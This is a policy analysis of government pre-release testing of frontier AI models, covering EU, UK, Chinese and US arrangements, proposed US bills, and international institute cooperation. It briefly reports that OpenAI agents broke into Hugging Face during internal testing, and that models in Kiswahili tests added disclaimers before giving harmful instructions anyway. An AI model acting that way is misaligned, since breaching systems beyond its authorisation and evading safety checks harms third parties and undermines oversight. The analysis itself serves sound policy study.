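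On 10 September Regnier confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) adds that the deal did not include the newer Mythos 5.1, which the British institute did not receive either. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

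The AI Office, which holds the legal powers, has not publicly reported any access to Mythos of its own. ENISA does not enforce the AI Act, and it seems to have wanted the model largely to find and fix flaws in its own side's software, as Anthropic's other partners did. That work is useful, but it differs from judging whether the model is safe to sell.

Britain has no law compelling access, yet it saw Mythos about five months before any EU body did. This is only weak evidence against binding access, because the Commission could not compel anyone until 2 August. For most of the negotiation it relied on voluntary cooperation, as Britain had, but with less experience and no established testing team. The approach of that date may even have helped the Commission, although nothing public shows that it did.

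After 2 August the difficulty was legal, because Anthropic had not put Mythos on general sale in Europe. It is unclear whether supplying a model to a few selected partners counts as placing it on the market, and the answer might depend on whether any of those partners were in the EU. If it does not count, the Commission had no right to demand the model. The law is weakest for models that developers consider too dangerous to release, which are also the models governments most want to see early.

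American law could also obstruct European demands for access. If the United States required a licence before foreigners could use a model, as it did for 18 days in June, a company that received such a demand might have to break either American or European law.

### One office for 27 countries

Each of the EU's 27 member states sets up its own supervisors for most AI products, but the AI Office alone supervises the providers of general-purpose models. It also oversees AI systems that a company builds on its own model, and those that are part of the largest online platforms and search engines.

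A developer therefore sends one set of documents to one office, and one request for access covers the whole market. If the member states shared this job, the developer could face 27 interpretations of the law and 27 demands for the same weights, each of which would add to the risk of theft. The objection that some companies raise to overlapping institutes hardly applies to this arrangement.

It also protects the rules from delays by national governments. ERR News' *European Commission demands Estonia quickly develop AI supervision framework* reports that the Commission criticised Estonia in November for being late to set up its national supervision. This delay does not affect the supervision of OpenAI or Google as model providers. Liisa Pakosta, the responsible Estonian minister, would like one central EU authority to supervise the other AI systems too.

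In practice, the division of responsibility is less clear. When OpenAI offered its cyber model in May, the Commission had not decided whether ENISA, the AI Office or another department should receive it. The Commission has also designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act, so a separate enforcement team assesses its risks. Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface has proposed that this team and the AI Office connect their assessments. The AI Act also does not prevent a member state's own institute from asking a company for voluntary access.

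### China's filing system

China's rules apply to AI services offered to the public, not to models as such. Forbes' *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington* (2026) describes the Interim Measures of 2023, which cover generative AI services with "public opinion properties" or "capacity for social mobilization". In practice, that includes almost any chatbot open to the Chinese public. The provider must carry out a security assessment and file the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

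The provider runs the first tests itself or hires someone to run them. A technical standard from February 2024, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The provider submits its assessment report with the test questions, its list of blocked keywords, the rules its staff used to label training data, and its user agreement. The regulator's provincial office reviews the file and tries out the service, and the national office makes the final decision.

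The standard's first category of unacceptable content is material that violates "core socialist values", and other categories include discrimination and breaches of privacy. These tests show whether a chatbot will say something forbidden, but much less about whether the underlying model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, which is what British and American testers mostly look for. According to Forbes, Beijing and Washington both want to look at models before the public gets them, but China's reviews are tied to censorship and state supervision.

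Companies generally wait for the filing to go through before they launch, so the filing works much like a licence. The Measures also require providers to cooperate with inspections and explain their training data and algorithms. A provider that refuses can receive a warning and an order to correct the problem, then an order to suspend the service. If a service from abroad breaks the rules, the regulator can have it blocked.

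The requirement has little direct effect on the leading American developers. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in mainland China, so they have nothing to file, and the Chinese government gains no access to their models this way. The requirement mainly affects Chinese developers, but it also affects foreign companies that want to sell a product with a chatbot in China. These companies must either get their own service through the process or build on a Chinese model that has already passed.

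The Measures apply only to models that their developers have offered to the public in China. A Chinese laboratory can therefore develop a model and use it internally without filing, much as a developer in Europe can under the AI Act.

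## Bills in Congress that would make access compulsory

The June 2026 order left American developers free to withhold models from government testers, and as of early December no federal law had changed that. Of the main bills and drafts before Congress, only the American AI Security Act and the draft SAFE AI Act would require developers to give government testers access to the model itself. The FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act would instead require developers to give private evaluators access.

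Congress had passed none of these bills. Any bill that it does not pass by 3 January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

### The American AI Security Act

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. The House sent it to the Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees. Under the bill, the Commerce Department would work with the Defense Department, the National Security Agency (NSA) and other officials to write rules for "covered" models.

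MeriTalk reports that developers would have to give the NSA access to each covered model, and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans, before its first release and again after any substantial modification. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. This is broader than the June order, which covers models based only on their cyber abilities.

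An example shows how the procedure would work. Suppose that the rules are in force, that the clock starts when the NSA receives a model, and that a developer finishes one in early 2028:

- 1 March: The developer gives the NSA access to the model and hands over the documents. It cannot release the model yet.
- 31 March: The first 30 days end. The NSA has not finished, so it uses the 30-day extension.
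- 20 April: The NSA finds that the model gives useful help with a nerve agent, and recommends a stronger filter.
- 27 April: The developer has added the filter and can release the model.
- 1 September: The developer finishes a substantially modified version. The NSA can take until 31 October to review it.

If the NSA had still been working when the extension ran out on 30 April, the developer could have released the model without the agency's recommendations.

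Sixty days is generous compared with UK AISI's access to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which lasted less than a week. The deadline also protects developers from having to wait indefinitely for an agency to finish. But an agency without enough testers would lose its say over a model if it ran late, which would be most likely with the models that are hardest to test.

The deadline would not help a developer that disagrees with the NSA. If the agency had recommended removing most of the model's knowledge of chemistry, the developer would generally have had to comply or not release the model. Such a recommendation is close to an order, so in practice the bill would create a licensing requirement with a deadline.

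Gottheimer argued on 17 November that voluntary testing cannot replace national security oversight, and that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to do the government's job. Private testers' lack of clearances is a weak reason for compulsion, because CAISI's voluntary agreements already allow classified tests. Compulsion would, however, give the government access to models from developers that decline testing or submit only some of their models.

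The bill might not have prevented the incidents that worried Congress most in 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test of an unreleased model. The NSA would have had a right to see that model beforehand only if the Commerce Department counted internal use as deployment.

### FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE

The three broader proposals are at different stages. Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. Trahan published a summary of a revised version on 19 November but had not published the new text a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan might go ahead without him.

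The outline of the SAFE AI Act also came out on 19 November, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), and a discussion draft was out by 4 December. Celeste Maloy is a Republican, and the other two sponsors are Democrats. Senator Mark Warner has proposed a different bill with the same name. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to his press release on Targeted News Service.

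*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills. All would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The table combines this comparison with details from the July version of FRONTIER, and the revision may change those details.

| | FRONTIER (revised) | MONITOR | Draft SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Private evaluators; licensed by the government in the July version | Private evaluators | Government evaluators working inside the companies |
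| When | Continuously for the largest developers (July version) | Before release | Before internal use and before release |
| Who can block release | The Commerce Secretary, by emergency order (July version) | The government, by refusing approval | The Commerce Secretary |
| Standard | No binding federal safety standard | Approval by the regulator | Safety standards set by the government |
| When duties begin | Main rules due within 180 days (July version) | No date in Hashim and colleagues' comparison | Emergency powers almost at once, most duties after 18 months |

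FRONTIER is the least demanding of the three. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* of the July version (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), it covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. Every developer of such a model would have to publish a report on it and tell the government about serious incidents. Developers with larger revenues and AI spending would also have to publish a safety plan and pay for a yearly audit. Only those with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development over three years would need continuous assessment by a licensed private evaluator.

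That evaluator could see the company's unredacted records at any time. If it found an "imminent catastrophic risk", it would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident involving weapons, crimes committed by the model without meaningful human oversight, or escape from human control. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for 45 days after a preliminary finding, or for 90 days, renewable, after a full finding. A company that defied an order could be fined up to $10 million a day for each violation, and wilful defiance would be a crime.

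This procedure does not give government testers access to the model. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, describes FRONTIER as "a visibility bill at heart". The Secretary would have strong powers to stop a model but would depend on the company and its evaluator to learn that it was dangerous.

The evaluator's benchmark is also loose. A developer meets it by reducing risks enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If the evaluator simply compares expected values, almost any model would pass. A 5% chance of a $1 billion disaster has an expected cost of $50 million, and a popular model could easily be worth more than that to its users. An evaluator could apply the test more strictly, but the July summary does not require it to.

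MONITOR would require approval before every release of an advanced model, which makes it a true licensing bill. Hashim and colleagues write that it would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach, except that releasing a model without approval would be illegal.

Schiff's bill still leaves testing to private organisations. In September he had praised the idea of putting independent monitors inside AI companies (Schiff (2026), *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*) and argued that a law was needed to make all companies accept them. Anthropic and OpenAI had volunteered that month to host such monitors.

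The SAFE draft goes furthest on access. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before the companies used them internally, the stage at which the worst known accidents of 2026 happened. Neither the EU's AI Act nor the June order clearly covers that stage. The draft would also let the Commerce Department's testing centre limit how fast a company's models improve and require "meaningful human oversight" of AI development. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable when their models caused unintended harm to third parties.

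Its main weakness is the 18-month delay. Eighteen months before December 2026, Lutnick had just renamed the American institute CAISI, and Mythos did not exist. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders during the delay, but without the embedded evaluators who are supposed to detect the emergency. Some delay is unavoidable because the government would have to write standards and hire testers, who are in short supply. Congress could shorten it by having the right of access take effect before the safety standards.

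Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a model slowed or shut down after a serious incident, but would not give the government a right to test models. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it on 23 July. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill applies to systems offered to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. On that reading, it would not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face two weeks earlier.

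### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask for

Both companies now say they want federal rules. OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. If a law also put CAISI in charge of federal testing, as OpenAI wants, it could give government testers direct access, depending on whether companies had to submit their models. OpenAI does not support a permanent ceiling on what AI can do. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* describes OpenAI's position as raising limits gradually while safety techniques improve.

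Anthropic went further and drafted a bill, which it shared privately with members of Congress. Politico published the draft on 16 October. According to Baker Botts' summary, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), large developers would have to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators registered with the department would regularly review each developer and its models, and would have 72 hours to report any imminent risk of the kinds that the bill lists.

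To suspend a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the model could foreseeably cause a disaster in the near future, one that does more than $1 billion in damage or kills or badly hurts more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend a model.

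Under this arrangement, the government would learn about a model from a private evaluator's report. Private evaluators can often hire faster and pay more than a government agency, and they could start before the government had built up a large testing staff. But they usually lack classified knowledge, and the draft would give the government no right to rerun a test itself if it disagreed with their report.

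Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that evaluators could certify themselves, whereas FRONTIER would license them. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expects such evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits. This is a serious problem if the developer chooses and pays its evaluator, because it has little reason to pick a strict one. Licensing would help because a lax evaluator could lose its licence.

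The two bills also differ on whether a model stays available during a dispute. Under the July version of FRONTIER, the Secretary could suspend a model first, and the developer could then demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Under Anthropic's draft, the model would stay available until a judge ruled against it. The judge would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators and would have to consider the harm an order would cause the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complained that the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

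Lutnick sent his June letter without giving Anthropic a hearing, which explains some of this caution. Requiring officials to go to court first would make it harder for them to punish a company they disliked. But for a fast-moving danger, it seems better to prevent abuse by having a judge review an emergency order within days, roughly as FRONTIER provides, so that the public is protected in the meantime.

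FRONTIER also has some protection against another such letter. Under its July version, federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through the emergency order. The government could still try to cite a different reason, such as keeping a model away from foreign intelligence services, which was one of the grounds for the letter to Anthropic.

Hashim accepts that the draft improves on FRONTIER in some areas, including company security and the risks of automated AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the draft's language on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

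Anthropic's position has since changed. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline for legislation that includes risk assessments before training or internal use, and outside evaluators with "employee-like access" inside each company (Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*). The government could block models it considered unsafe, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. The outline is much closer to the SAFE draft than to Anthropic's own October bill, although the evaluators would still be independent and not government staff. Until the outline becomes bill text, it is hard to tell how much of the court procedure would survive.

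### One federal rule or many state ones

Companies also want a federal law because the states have begun to write their own. Tam's *United States* lists the main ones: California's law on safety plans and incident reports took effect in January 2026, New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028.

These duties concern documents and audits, and do not require companies to give government testers access to models. They still affect the prospects for federal access, because companies and some Republicans have wanted a federal law to override state laws in return for supporting it.

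The practical case for a single rule is that a developer sells the same model in every state, so different incident definitions or audit standards create extra work for little extra safety. Representative Scott Peters, a Democratic supporter of FRONTIER, praised its uniform standards as an alternative to fifty sets of state rules (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). This argument is weaker for the largest developers, which can easily afford lawyers in three states.

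Companies also have a more self-interested reason to support a federal law. If it overrides stricter state laws, they only have to persuade lawmakers once, in Washington. Anthropic's draft, for example, would override state laws on frontier safety, prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, and give the Commerce Department no power to set standards for evaluators or models. Congress, which has yet to pass any such rules, would then be the only body that could tighten them.

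The first version of the Trahan and Obernolte proposal, a 269-page draft from June called the Great American AI Act, would have overridden for three years state laws on how developers build AI models. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that it would have displaced a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on AI watermarks. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote to oppose it, warning that the industry would "weaponize such a provision in court" against state measures, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

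The sponsors responded by narrowing the clause. The July version of FRONTIER would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in only three areas: transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. It would not affect state laws that protect children, rules on how people use AI, or laws that apply to every business. Opponents were still dissatisfied because those three areas are the core of the California, New York and Illinois laws. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation also objected, in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, that the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations.

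Trahan made a further concession in November, revising her bill so that it would override only state laws that are less protective than the federal one. Lieu, who is about to join the Democratic leadership in the House, has said he would reject a federal standard that prevents states from passing stronger laws. According to Hashim and colleagues, none of the three broader bills would now override stronger state laws.

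This is good for the states but makes a federal law less attractive to companies, which would have to follow the federal rules and could still face a stricter law in any state. If companies were supporting FRONTIER mainly to escape state laws, some may now oppose it, which may partly explain why Obernolte has not joined the revision.

The White House has also opposed state legislation. In February it told Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier AI bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican. The bill had cleared a state House committee without dissent but then died in the state Senate.

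### Objections to compulsion and the votes it would need

Trump objects that regulation would ruin the industry. After Amodei called in September for slower development and other AI leaders agreed, Trump asked when industry leaders had ever before called for rules that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". He also called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax". House Speaker Mike Johnson said, more mildly, that Congress should not rush (WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026)).

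A 60-day review is unlikely to bankrupt a leading developer, and a shorter delay to GPT-5.6 did OpenAI no obvious harm. Johnson's concern deserves more weight, because a hurried law could require testing methods that soon become outdated. FRONTIER would partly address this by letting officials raise the coverage thresholds and write the detailed requirements later. It would also address the worry about smaller firms by applying the heaviest duties only to developers that spend billions.

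A coalition including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute wrote to Senate leaders on 16 September, in a letter published by ARI (2026), that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow". The coalition asked for government-set standards, compulsory independent audits and a federal floor. FRONTIER meets only some of these demands, since it sets no binding safety standard.

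Others consider all of these bills too weak. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban "superintelligent" AI permanently and pause advanced development until a new federal department sets safety requirements. Sanders plans to revive their bill in January.

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a separate bill in September but had not yet published a text. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would let the government block unsafe models, allow companies to challenge the decision in court, and override state laws. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers must work with government experts to verify and test their models, which would make the bill closer to compulsory government access than FRONTIER is.

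Democrats will control both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so at least four Republicans would have to vote with them. If Trump vetoed a bill and every member voted, supporters would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him. The Republican sponsors of the American AI Security Act and the SAFE draft therefore matter a good deal, and the FRONTIER Act would be harder to pass without Obernolte. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring sees openings for bipartisan laws but considers their scope and timing uncertain.

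## The objection that too many institutes will ask for the same models

An American testing law would determine only what developers must do for the US government. Developers sell the same models in most of the world, and more than a dozen governments now have their own testing bodies. Since 2024, companies have warned that they could end up submitting each model for testing many times.

### What the companies have said

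The best-known complaint comes from Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs. In April 2024 he told Politico that AI companies could not be "jumping through hoops in each and every single different jurisdiction", and that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute. Meta had an interest in making this argument, because it was about to release new models without having let the British institute test them. Only about five such institutes had opened by then, so the problem he described barely existed. Meta also made little visible use of its relationship with the American institute, and in May 2026 it was still not among the five companies with announced testing agreements there.

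At a conference the same year, Clegg warned more broadly that AI policy could fragment unless governments agreed on a common approach, according to the IAPP (2024), an association of privacy professionals.

OpenAI has made a similar argument, though mostly about laws. In a letter to California, OpenAI (2025) asked the state to "avoid duplication and inconsistencies" between its rules and those of similar democracies, and pointed out that the EU's Code of Practice already covered much of what California was considering. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* calls for common standards so that people can compare test results. According to the news site Demystify, OpenAI's Chris Lehane has also proposed linking CAISI with institutes around the world for coordinated testing.

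The other large developers have complained less about the number of institutes. Anthropic's Jack Clark objected in 2024 that testing before release was hard to do, which would be true even with a single institute, and CEPA quotes him calling outside testing "a really important part of the AI ecosystem". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has supported the idea of an American standards body. Microsoft signed agreements with the American and British institutes at the same time, and in October 2026 its president, Brad Smith, said Britain was well placed to help lead work on safety guidelines.

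The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published a report on outside testing in August 2025. The Forum describes the burden each outside test places on a developer and recommends that developers engage testers "at the times and depths" most likely to produce useful results. It does not complain about national institutes. Companies already invite private evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research to test their models, so they don't object to extra testers as such, but they want to choose who tests, when and how deeply. That is harder when the tester is a government.

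### Staff time, delay, standards and security

The objection combines four problems, which grow at different rates as more institutes take part. Suppose a developer releases eight models a year. If every institute tests each model before release, ten institutes would run 80 tests a year and two would run 16. Suppose also that each test occupies two of the developer's engineers for three weeks, each review lasts 30 days, and each institute has a 1% chance per year of leaking something sensitive. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates.

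| Illustrative cost | Two institutes | Ten institutes |
|---|---|---|
| Tests a year | 16 | 80 |
| Company engineers, averaged over a 48-week year | 2 | 10 |
| Delay to each model, reviews in sequence | 60 days | 300 days |
| Delay to each model, reviews in parallel | 30 days | 30 days |
| Engineers busy at once, reviews in parallel | 4 | 20 |
| Chance of at least one leak in a year | 2% | 10% |

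The staff time needed grows in proportion to the number of tests. Ten engineers are not many for a company with thousands of employees, but they would have to know the model and its safeguards well, and the company needs the same people in the weeks before a launch. The Frontier Model Forum adds that repeating a developer's own tests in full takes a lot of computing power.

The delay depends almost entirely on whether the reviews happen one after another or at the same time. Ten consecutive 30-day reviews would hold a model back for 300 days, by which time it would probably be out of date. Even two would take 60 days, longer than the gap of about 46 days between this developer's releases. If the institutes work at the same time, the delay is only as long as the slowest review, though the company has to support every team in the same month. The American and British institutes tested Claude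 3.5 Sonnet at the same time in 2024. The threat to a release schedule therefore comes mainly from any government that insists on finishing its review before the others start.

Conflicting standards are a separate problem. The Frontier Model Forum observes that the field lacks technical standards, so outside testers design and analyse their studies inconsistently and their results are hard to compare. If a model solved a hacking task in one of ten attempts, one institute might call it dangerous because it succeeded once, while another might call it safe because it usually failed.

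As long as neither institute can block the model, the company has to explain itself twice but can still sell one product despite the disagreement. The conflict becomes expensive once governments attach legal consequences to their own tests. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from a Washington think tank, warns that proving a product safe "according to 10 different metrics from 10 different jurisdictions" is inefficient and can cost too much to be worthwhile. So far the EU comes closest to attaching such consequences, and it has one supervisor for all 27 members.

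Security risk grows with every additional institute. If each has a chance p of a leak and the leaks are independent, the chance of at least one among n institutes is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

In practice, some institutes would be less secure than others, and the least secure could account for most of the risk. The Forum wants testers to show that they can protect sensitive material before they receive it. This condition is reasonable and would probably exclude some newer institutes. The harm also depends on what leaks, because a company can cancel a stolen API password within minutes but can do nothing about a stolen copy of the weights.

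### The precedent on weights

When Britain asked for model weights in 2023, the developers also worried that giving them to one government would make it harder to refuse the next. A company that has never handed over its weights can give every government the same refusal, but once it has made an exception for Britain, it would have to tell another government that it trusts that government less, perhaps while trying to win business there. If it agreed, another copy of the weights would need protection, in a place where the company might have little influence.

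This is a good reason to be careful with weights, but companies sometimes apply it too broadly and argue against access in general. They already treat some governments differently from others without obvious damage. Anthropic let British testers examine Mythos Preview while the European Commission waited for months, and OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in mainland China. Deep access also doesn't require giving away a copy, because testers can work on the weights at the company's premises.

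A government's leverage also depends more on its market than on what another government received. The Commission's new right to request weights comes from its own regulation and would exist even if no company had ever shared weights with Britain. That regulation may therefore be the most important precedent, because other large markets can copy it, and a developer that had complied in Europe would find it awkward to claim elsewhere that compliance was impossible.

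### How many institutes exist, and how many test early

CEPA's fourteen jurisdictions are the ten members of an international network of institutes (Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States) plus Brazil, China, Germany and Israel. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts similar bodies in ten countries besides Britain. The counts probably differ because they define these bodies differently. For example, the Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained* argued in 2024 that the EU's AI Office is not really a safety institute, because it is a regulator with a much wider remit.

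Only the United States and Britain are publicly known to test leading models regularly before release. In October 2026 a British minister confirmed that UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, under voluntary agreements (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). But Henry de Zoete, the director of UK AISI, told the chair of a parliamentary committee that nobody outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1 at its release, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

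The EU comes next, some way behind. ENISA, its cybersecurity agency, gained access to Mythos 5 about three months after the model launched, and by early December the AI Office had not announced any model tests. Some of the other eleven institutes may have private arrangements with developers, but there is no public sign that any regularly tests unreleased models.

The demands that Clegg feared have therefore not materialised. Governments have had more trouble getting access than companies have had fending off requests. The developers may face duplicate tests from their own government sooner than from a foreign one, because several American agencies now help review models alongside the renamed CAISI.

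Money partly explains why so few institutes test early. Mint's *AI oversight* puts the British institute's annual budget at about £66 million and its technical staff at more than 100. Even the American institute has far less money. In 2024, Canada's institute had a budget of 50 million Canadian dollars over five years. An institute of that size could not thoroughly test eight models a year from one developer, let alone from five.

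Under a voluntary system, developers also choose which institutes to work with. Some told the Centre for Future Generations privately that they worked with the British institute because it did the best work. Developers can refuse an institute that has little to offer, so the number of serious testers stays small without a treaty.

Laws could change this, but most governments have not written any that would. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counted 23 provisions that create institutes, test programmes and similar structures but impose no evaluation requirement. Companies have more reason to worry about the 30 provisions it found that make evaluation the job of a national authority, because such an authority will eventually want models to evaluate. Canada's national research council, for instance, has recently advertised for staff to evaluate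 frontier models.

### What another tester adds

A second test of the same model can add to the first, contrary to the objection. The Frontier Model Forum itself writes that confidence in a model's safety grows when several independent parties reach similar conclusions by different methods. A new tester may also find a risk that the others missed.

The size of this benefit depends on how many testers there already are. Suppose, again only for illustration, that each institute has a 50% chance of finding a particular flaw, independently of the others. With two institutes, the chance that at least one finds it is 75%. With three it is 87.5%, and with ten it is 99.9%. The second tester adds 25 percentage points, while the tenth adds about a tenth of a point. But each tester adds the same amount to the company's staff costs. On these assumptions, there is a good case for two or three thorough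 testers and a poor one for ten.

Real institutes are less independent than this, so even the second one probably adds less. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several national institutes use Inspect, the British institute's free testing software. Sharing software saves time and makes results easier to compare, but a fault in it could mislead all its users. Common standards have the same drawback. They would reduce the burden on companies partly by making the tests more alike, and similar tests are more likely to miss the same things.

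Governments also hold different secrets. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal framework lists classified intelligence and expertise in chemical, biological and nuclear defence among the things the American government has that no company can replicate. Britain and France also have nuclear weapons programmes and intelligence services, and they do not share everything they know with the United States. This supports early access for a few states with relevant secrets and secure facilities, but it is a much weaker argument for giving it to a country that has neither.

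Every country, however, has citizens to protect, and some of the risks they face are local. Kenya's institute has written tests for fraud, phishing and impersonation, and has checked how models respond to harmful requests in Kiswahili. An American tester would be unlikely to do this well. But Kenya could do most of this through a public interface soon after a launch, since a model that writes convincing scams in Kiswahili can still be corrected then. Early access matters more where a few days of public use could cause irreversible harm.

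In guidance for evaluators with limited resources, the French institute recommends first establishing which decision the work will inform, for whom, and what result would change that decision. These questions could also help sort the stronger requests for access from the weaker ones. An institute that would warn hospitals about a new kind of cyberattack can answer them well, while one that wants early access mainly because other countries have it would struggle to do so.

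### The International Network and its joint tests

Governments set up a network of institutes partly to avoid repeating one another's work. Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, launched it at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and its members first met in San Francisco that November. Its founding statement promises "complementarity and interoperability" between institutes. CSIS expected members to save time and money by coordinating their roles and avoiding duplicate research.

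The members have published three joint testing exercises. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined what each institute did in them. As of November 2026, they had found no later published exercise.

| Exercise | Subject | Leading institutes |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Pilot, including tests in Swahili and Yoruba | Britain, Singapore, United States |
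| February 2025 | Whether models follow safety rules in different languages | Britain, Japan, Singapore |
| July 2025 | AI agents: leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity | Britain, Japan, Singapore |

The second exercise came closest to the division of labour that companies might want. After the institutes discussed which kinds of harm to look for, Singapore ran the tests for ten languages on its own platform. It also wrote the guide for judging the answers and built the tool that calculated the scores. Other members supplied people who knew the languages. Kenya labelled and analysed the Kiswahili answers, and Canada did the same for Cantonese and Farsi. Australia ran some tests independently. According to the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), the aim was to build a better shared method for testing in many languages.

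The language specialists found behavior that an English test would miss. In Kiswahili, models sometimes added a disclaimer and then gave part of the harmful instructions anyway. A program that looked only for the disclaimer could have counted this as a refusal.

In the third exercise the institutes tested agents (Australian government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025)). Kenya wrote new tasks, and France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office ran tests or variations of them. The United States did not take part. The automated scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. No Indian institute belonged to the network, so no member came from a country where Telugu or Hindi is widely spoken. A shared test that replaces ten separate ones can therefore be much less accurate for some countries than for others.

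Adan and colleagues' main finding is that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. Neither Kenya nor Canada is recorded as running a model in any of the three exercises. Kenya wrote fraud tasks, but a lead institute ran them and scored the answers with its own tools. The records do not show whether Kenya and Canada wanted a larger part. Still, an institute that only labels answers cannot repeat the test if it doubts the result.

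The joint exercises are useful research on methods, but they provide little evidence about whether institutes could share access to an unreleased model. When the American and British institutes signed a memorandum on close cooperation in April 2024, they planned at least one joint exercise on "a publicly accessible model", according to a British government document quoted in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). Testing public models avoids the hardest questions, such as which government receives the model, who may see its secrets and who pays if something leaks.

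In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made Britain its coordinator (UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*). The new name drops the word "safety" and reflects a narrower focus on measuring models well. That focus makes agreement easier, since a government that opposes AI regulation can still want accurate measurements.

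### Dividing the work

Institutes could also specialise and rely on each other. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* gives the example of one institute studying the internal workings of models while another studies biological risks. It argues that companies would also welcome some harmonisation. Each institute could then build more expertise in its own subject, and a developer would answer questions about biology only once.

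The arrangement would work best for research. It is riskier for testing before a launch, because if the institute responsible for biological testing lost access, funding or staff, every country would lose its only biological test. All three could happen. CAISI has lost several leaders since 2025, and Anthropic has withheld a model from the British institute.

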